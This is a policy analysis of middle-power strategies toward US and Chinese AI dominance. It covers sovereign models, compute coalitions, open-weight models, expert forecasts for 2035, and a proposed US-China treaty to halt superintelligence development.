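Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that an underfunded attempt to build frontier models can leave a country in an unprofitable second tier, near the frontier but never at it. Companies and security agencies will generally prefer the best model they can get. A model that never leads can still be worth having as a fallback, but users who mainly want protection from a cutoff can also download a Chinese model for free. Mistral therefore has to offer something more, such as accountability to European courts. That may be enough for a defence ministry, and the French one announced an agreement with Mistral in January 2026.

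Washington could hinder such a project without attacking it openly, by refusing licences for the next generation of chips. Independence is difficult even in software. In January 2026 South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from a state-backed contest to build a national model, because Naver had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen.

### Pooling resources: the European Union and a wider coalition

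The EU plans to spend €20 billion on shared computing sites. The European Commission's plan allows for up to five very large sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Chatham House puts the spending at about 5 percent of the $500 billion announced for Stargate, the American data-centre project led by OpenAI, and expects Europe to remain dependent on American cloud companies. The clearest result so far is JUPITER, a shared supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025 and runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

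In the interview with Reed, Leicht estimated that allied democracies would need $500 billion over four years and about three million Blackwell-class chips for a frontier project. That is six times as many chips as all five EU sites together would hold. It is also about half the chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, so a coalition would have to buy out other customers' contracts.

The cost looks less prohibitive if several countries share it. $125 billion is less than 0.4 percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, which is roughly $35 trillion. Leicht still thinks they probably won't share it. Finance ministries would be lending to a venture with no clear customers, and every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost. By that reckoning, it has already reached $600 billion.

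The project would also depend on the United States, the country it was meant to replace. Its engineers would need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, without which they would fall further behind every month. The US government could withhold both, impose tariffs on unrelated goods or stop sharing intelligence. It would have a plausible reason to do so, because having just restricted Fable 5 as too dangerous for the open market, it would be very unlikely to help foreigners build an equivalent it couldn't control. A coalition would therefore need leverage of its own. The best source is probably semiconductor equipment, although that equipment gave the Dutch little leverage.

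Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a more selective approach, in which "bridge powers" would share the first, most expensive stage of training, then concentrate on research that doesn't depend on matching the leaders' scale. They would also specialise in reliability, because hospitals and other demanding customers want to be able to control and trust AI before they use it widely. This is cheaper, but it relies on finding a research direction that richer American and Chinese developers have neglected and can't quickly copy.

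Foreign developers also want to sell in the EU, which gives its rules some force. Few other middle powers use access to their markets this way. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The EU's law could fail as leverage if developers sell the same model everywhere and only write more documents for European customers.

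### Adopting others' systems quickly: Singapore

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers could lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, because they have working bureaucracies and industries to transform and needn't spend their effort on "a race they were never going to win". WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes a similar case for Britain and Canada. Models close to the frontier can provide most of the benefit in manufacturing, health care or shipping, although in some military uses a tiny advantage may decide the outcome.

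Singapore is a good test case because it adopts AI quickly and buys from both the United States and China. In 2024 the government promised more than S$1 billion (about US$750 million) over five years for compute, training and industry. Microsoft estimated that 61 percent of working-age people in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28 percent in the United States. The estimate doesn't measure how much those users gain from AI.

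Singapore has about 1.4 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds, less than a third of what the UAE plans for one AI campus, and it has little land for more. Its national AI programme built an early version of its Southeast Asian language model on Meta's Llama and a later version on Alibaba's Qwen. *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* (Low, 2025) describes the aim for such countries as staying relevant rather than catching up. But few can copy Singapore, because it was a trusted regional base for American and Chinese firms long before they sold AI.

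A superpower can retaliate against a country that has adopted its AI simply by cutting off the service. Winter-Levy and Leicht think a cutoff would do limited harm now, because few hospitals or power grids need frontier AI to function. A cutoff will do more harm as an adoption strategy succeeds and more of these systems come to depend on AI.

A second danger is that the supplier keeps most of the gains. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks Leicht's plan to combine American models with European factories and industrial data. She argues that whoever controls the models and the compute will control the combination, which would extend Europe's dependence "from the cloud into the factory". She also objects, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, to the idea that Europe should accept almost any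 terms for access, including energy and permitting incentives for American data centres. She wants Europe to build its own systems instead.

How much a supplier can charge depends on the frontier premium, the extra value a frontier model gives the buyer over the alternatives. If a frontier model saves a German factory €10 million a year and a free open-weight model saves it €9 million after running costs, the factory would pay at most €1 million a year for the frontier model. If the free model saved only €2 million, a supplier without close competitors could charge up to €8 million. Caffarra's warning is therefore strongest if frontier models are as indispensable as her opponents say. Competition between American developers would also hold the price down, unless they all faced the same export ban.

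### Trading support for guarantees

Forethought has proposed a bargain between the United States and democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States could come to produce 99 percent of world output. Until then, it argues, Washington needs allies to stay ahead of China. Under the bargain, these democracies would provide chips and diplomatic and military support in return for the same commercial access to AI that American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces.

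To make sure the promise is kept, the allies would host data centres, use American AI so widely that its developers couldn't do without their business, and buy large stakes in the leading companies. They would also maintain relations with China. If the United States refused them access and China offered it, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead.

Under the bargain, the allies deliver their chips early, but the United States has to keep its promise later, when superintelligence may have made the allies unnecessary. Forethought suggests that the allies eventually demand "kill switches", some means of destroying American data centres if Washington breaks the deal. As a second safeguard, they would insist on superintelligence designed to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty.

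Forethought admits that this would be hard. A binding refusal would have to survive retraining, new laws and even an American attack on the computers running the AI, so the United States would in effect hand lasting military power to a machine. Inspectors couldn't verify the refusal by examining one training run, because they would have to judge whether any group of people or other AI systems could overpower the AI. Stronger middle powers would prevent a political failure in one country from becoming a global one, but Forethought acknowledges that more centres of power could also mean more wars and more reckless racing.

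The threat to side with China is the weakest part for now. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as equal to the G7 and its partners in AI models, but rates the G7 side as dominant in chips and cloud services. Some of the strength in chips comes from the allies themselves, so the balance would change greatly if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea defected together, but the Dutch negotiations give little reason to expect that.

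### Preserving choice, or downloading the models

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from Brookings, another Washington think tank, recommends that middle powers avoid relying on either the United States or China. It argues that none of them can match either country alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful control over their technology. It proposes that they control selected parts of the system rather than all of it, an approach it calls "modular sovereignty", and make binding agreements to buy from one another.

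An earlier paper from Brookings (2026) describes practical steps for reducing dependence. A government lists its dependencies at each layer, from minerals to applications, starts with those it can feasibly reduce, and finds additional suppliers. It also writes technical standards and purchasing rules that let users move their data and software elsewhere. A hospital that can switch AI models in a week is much less vulnerable to a cutoff than one that needs two years.

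This approach doesn't require anyone to threaten Washington, and it would be useful in all four Carnegie scenarios. But countries have a real choice of models and hardly any choice of chips. They would also be tempted to break their agreements to buy from one another as soon as an American product was better or cheaper.

Supporters of open-weight models think these models already give middle powers much of the independence they need. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that users can download Chinese models, adapt them to local languages and run them without a hyperscale data centre. Researchers in Montreal trained a version of Qwen on 20 African languages. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H100 GPUs.

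If ten million people in a country each used 50,000 tokens a day and each server produced 10,000 tokens a second, the country would need about 580 servers, or some 4,600 chips, running constantly. Many middle powers could afford that, though they would have to buy the chips before any American embargo.

Security is the more serious objection. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that weaker models may be good enough for attackers but not for defenders, who have to find every flaw when an attacker needs only one. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht therefore recommends importing American frontier systems. Users of open-weight models also depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish them, and Beijing is considering limits that could prevent this.

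The three positions differ mostly in what they expect, so future events could help to decide between them.

| Position | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade support for guarantees (Forethought) | The frontier premium grows quickly, and an ally's threat to withhold supplies changes American policy | Washington breaks an access deal at little cost to itself |
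| Preserve choice (Brookings) | Users move important work between suppliers within weeks, and partners buy from one another even at a higher price | Either power successfully punishes states for dealing with the other |
| Rely on open-weight models (CIGI) | The lag stays at a few months or shrinks, and organisations using open models suffer no more break-ins than others | Chinese developers stop publishing, or the gap in cyber defence widens |

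The evidence for the open-weight view is currently strongest for ordinary work, and there is much less for cyber defence, as Kimi K3's test results suggest. The June 2026 cutoff was too short to show how well users would have coped with the substitutes. No ally has yet made the kind of threat Forethought recommends, so the Dutch case tests only whether the possibility of such a threat worried Washington, which it apparently did not.

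## Expert forecasts for 2035 and the proposal for a US-China treaty

The best strategy for a middle power depends partly on how many others will be able to build frontier models in 2035, and foreign-policy experts are almost evenly divided on the number. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations published in July 2026. The council emailed its members and partner institutes abroad and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June. Respondents placed a slider between 0, where only two or three actors can build frontier systems in 2035, and 100, where dozens can do so independently. Forty-six percent chose the concentrated half and 54 percent chose the other.

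Most respondents held strong views. Only 10 percent gave a score between 40 and 60, so an average would represent very few of them. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may disagree about whether more compute will keep making models better, or may understand diffusion differently. Different understandings of diffusion could explain much of the split, because the best models keep improving. By 2035, dozens of countries may well have models as good as the best of 2026, while only two or three actors can build the best models of 2035. One respondent might call that diffusion and another might call it concentration.

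The majority expecting diffusion also depends on who answered. Of the respondents who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older. Only 32 percent of that group expected concentration, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, about 57 percent would have expected concentration. The sample was also 84 percent North American, and far more respondents claimed expertise in international relations than in AI.

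### What the survey can say about two powers

A respondent who expects "two or three actors" may not expect a two-power order, because an actor can be a company. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the only frontier developers left in 2035, the forecast would be correct, but the United States would have no rival. One American and one Chinese developer would also fit the forecast, as would two American companies and a European one. The survey had no question about which countries the actors would come from or whether other states would have to choose between them. Nearly 70 percent of respondents expected frontier developers to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actors.

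Respondents agreed much more about governance. The mean score was 32 and the median 29 on a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. More than 80 percent of respondents answered below 50. The survey then asked how certain events would change these forecasts.

| Event | Most common view of its effect on frontier capability | Most common view of its effect on governance |
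|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation of a frontier developer | Concentrates it (over 60%) | Not reported |
| Serious AI accident | Concentrates it (over 60%) | Brings common rules (over 70%) |
| Major open-source frontier release | Spreads it (over 65%) | Not reported |
| Computing coalition of developing countries | Spreads it (over 65%) | Not reported |
| US-China conflict | Concentrates it (53%) | Fragments the rules (53%) |
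| Large protests against AI | Little effect (54%) | Brings common rules (44%) |

More than 70 percent of respondents thought a binding treaty would bring common rules, but 43 percent thought it would also concentrate capability. Brandt and Segal suspect that the 43 percent were thinking of nuclear arms control, which limited how many states could have the weapons.

The survey closed four days after the order that cut off Anthropic's models, so most answers probably predate the order. All of them predate Kimi K3, the Chinese model that revived talk of China catching up. The two events are evidence for opposite answers to the survey's main question.

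### How dangerous experts think centralised power is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of how severe the harm from AI would be, whereas the council asked what will happen. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the following five years. Power centralisation was among the five they expected to do the most severe harm.

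The experts gave the concentration of power a greater than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. Only four other risks stayed above 10 percent in that scenario. The estimate for an AI race between developers or states fell from 16.6 percent without new measures to 10 percent or less with them. The panel apparently thinks practical steps would do more to make a race safer than to keep power from concentrating.

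These percentages should be treated with a lot of caution. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, the collapse of democracy worldwide or a financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than half of what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks a chance above 5 percent, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be at most 0.95²⁴, or about 29 percent. The risks overlap, so the estimates imply a better chance than that, but the experts probably still overstated some of them. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages, but it doesn't show whether the experts feared a state, a company or a small group.

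### A prediction from 2017

Forecasts for 2035 can't be checked yet, but an older forecast can be partly checked. In *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a *New York Times* essay of June 2017, the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that most of the money from AI would go to the United States and China. His reason was the feedback between data, users and talent that Korinek and Vipra also describe. He also predicted that AI would destroy many jobs. Washington and Beijing could tax their AI companies to support the unemployed, but other governments would have no such companies to tax. They would have to become "economic dependents" of whichever country supplied their AI, accepting welfare subsidies in return for letting its companies profit from their citizens. Quartz's *The list of countries that will benefit from the AI revolution* reports a later interview in which Lee again named only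 the United States and China as well placed to benefit.

Lee was right about the United States and China. Nine years later, no developer outside the two countries is as close to the frontier as the Chinese ones, and most of the world's AI compute has gone to them. But they have split the money much less evenly than he expected, since Chinese AI firms earn only a fraction of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A good deal of the money also goes to Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch suppliers.

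His explanation has held up less well. Lee focused on data and barely mentioned chips, which have turned out to be the tighter limit. The companies he named as leaders included iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime in China and Uber in self-driving cars, and none of them leads frontier AI today. Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't exist yet. If companies with more data kept extending their lead, those newcomers should have had little chance. The advantage seems to belong to countries with capital, engineers and chips more than to the companies that were ahead in 2017.

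The dependence Lee foresaw hasn't arrived in the form he described. No country lives on American or Chinese welfare payments in exchange for letting those countries' companies profit from its users, and AI hasn't yet caused the mass unemployment that would make a government ask for such payments. For now, the main risk to states is losing access, as in June 2026. There is some sign, however, of the weakness in taxation that Lee predicted. Canada had the legal power to tax digital services, but in June 2025 it dropped a tax that fell mostly on American companies, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

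### Whether the two leaders can afford the race

The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google head Eric Schmidt, who also co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, agree with Lee that everyone else is becoming dependent. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay of 20 October 2026 calls the United States and China AI "empires", according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). But they doubt these empires will last, arguing that empires seldom fall to a rival and more often exhaust themselves defending what they hold. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) also centres its summary on this point.

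The essay mainly argues that a great power can have at most two of technological leadership, military commitments around the world and generous welfare for its citizens. Britain's public debt reached about 249 percent of GDP in 1945, and the country gave up its empire while building a welfare state. The United States paid about $881 billion in interest in 2024, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. China has cheap electricity and strong industry but pays for much of its effort through state banks and debt. The essay concludes that the contest may depend on who can keep paying for it, regardless of who reaches AGI first.

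The economist Andrew Watt objects that debt in a country's own currency is not a crushing burden, because the state issues the money it owes. He grants that American public finances are worrying and that Chinese local governments have borrowed heavily, but thinks sensible policy can correct both problems. His objection weakens the comparison with Britain, which was short of dollars after the Second World War and had to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States in 1946. Washington owes its debt in dollars, and Beijing owes most of its debt in yuan. Neither can create electricity, engineers or chips by issuing money, so a shortage of those is the more serious limit.

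The trilemma also fits China's budget better than America's, because American companies pay for most of the American AI effort. Federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025 was less than half a percent of the government's interest bill. Pension spending therefore has little effect on the money available for data centres. Public debt could still hurt by raising interest rates for everyone, but the more immediate danger to the American lead is that investors lose patience before AI earns enough.

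The essay's naval example is more useful. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much better than its predecessors that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914. But Britain stayed ahead of Germany, so the example is better evidence that a lead can become very expensive than that it will be lost. If the spending weakens both AI powers at the same rate, they may remain far ahead of everyone else. It would end a two-power order only if it weakened one of them much more than the other, or if a third state could afford to develop frontier AI by then.

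Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt suggest reducing the strain through arms control, with limits on models that can carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, though they expect these limits to be hard to supervise. Four months earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of such an agreement.

### The draft treaty against superintelligence

Two powers could also establish joint rule deliberately, through an agreement. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using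 existing AI.

The proposed treaty would limit the total arithmetic operations in a training run and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. A calculation for 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed shows that the two limits work together.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time 16 H100s would need to reach the lower limit |
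|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | About five years |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | About 18 days |
| Below 10²² | Free | – |

Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could thus break the monitoring rule in weeks but would need years to train a banned model. The ban is strict enough that it would have made DeepSeek's R1 illegal, since R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Mistral's planned site near Paris could exceed the limit in less than a day.

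Limits on compute alone would not work for long, because better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the monitoring limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that would make general AI more capable, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed about sevenfold. China has roughly a seventh as much compute as the US, so a secret discovery of that size could cancel the American advantage in training.

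Verification would start with finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored sites, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the monitoring. Governments would check the research ban by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. States outside the treaty could not get AI chips. If a state built superintelligence anyway, members could start with sanctions and go as far as disrupting the project.

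Finding every chip looks like the hardest part of enforcing the treaty. About 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in a month. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, and its median estimate would be enough for nearly 700 clusters of that size. China's government could find many of these chips if it wanted to, but the United States would have to believe that it had done so.

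The draft is also somewhat out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that was dangerous to use, because controlling use requires far more intrusive inspection than controlling training. The US government has since restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of what people could do with them, so a treaty signed now would probably have to cover the use of some existing models too.

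### Who would control the treaty

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the approval of only a small number of states, so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

The obvious objection is that the treaty would write existing inequality into law. Two governments would set limits for everyone, and a country that refused would lose its supply of chips. The ban would also preserve the current ranking, because people could keep using American models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but nobody could legally train a new one with more than 10²⁴. Most of the world already has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed, as Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of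 the Bipolar AI Race*, and the treaty could leave it with even less.

Scher and colleagues reply that power over AI is already distributed this way. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't bind any others, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They also argue that having no treaty would be worse, because one to ten people might then end up controlling the first superintelligence. The treaty would give governments time to settle who should control it.

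The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. No treaty can work without the United States and China, but they can't run this one alone, because tracking new chips requires Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Those three therefore have a strong case for being included from the start, which the wording on leverage would allow but doesn't guarantee.

Other states might also be able to improve the terms, as they did with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, countries without nuclear weapons won a promise of disarmament talks and a 25-year limit, after which the members would decide whether to renew the treaty. It now has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. A promise to share control later may be worth little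 if the treaty doesn't say when.

Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on whether superintelligence is near and would let one developer or state dominate the rest. If so, a joint veto by two rivals would concentrate power less than the likely alternative and give the trailing power less reason to attack first. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that AI will change the world only as fast as its institutions change, most countries would give up useful technology and accept a lower rank to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

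Either way, the result would differ from a world of two blocs. Other states couldn't build or buy a substitute for the best AI, but they wouldn't have to choose between Washington and Beijing, because they would depend on both.

### Where the official talks stand

The two governments are discussing something far smaller than a treaty. They held one round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the next formal steps came that September. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side warn the other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks left out export controls on chips.

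China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's later state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

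Progress since then is unclear. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying the dialogue had been launched. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the November round as due, and found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By early December, there was no public sign that the round had taken place.

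A channel for warnings could still be a first step toward a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose to reach theirs in stages, beginning with measures that build confidence and transparency. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. But the draft treaty relies on counting, inspecting and withholding chips, and Washington has so far kept its chip controls out of the talks.
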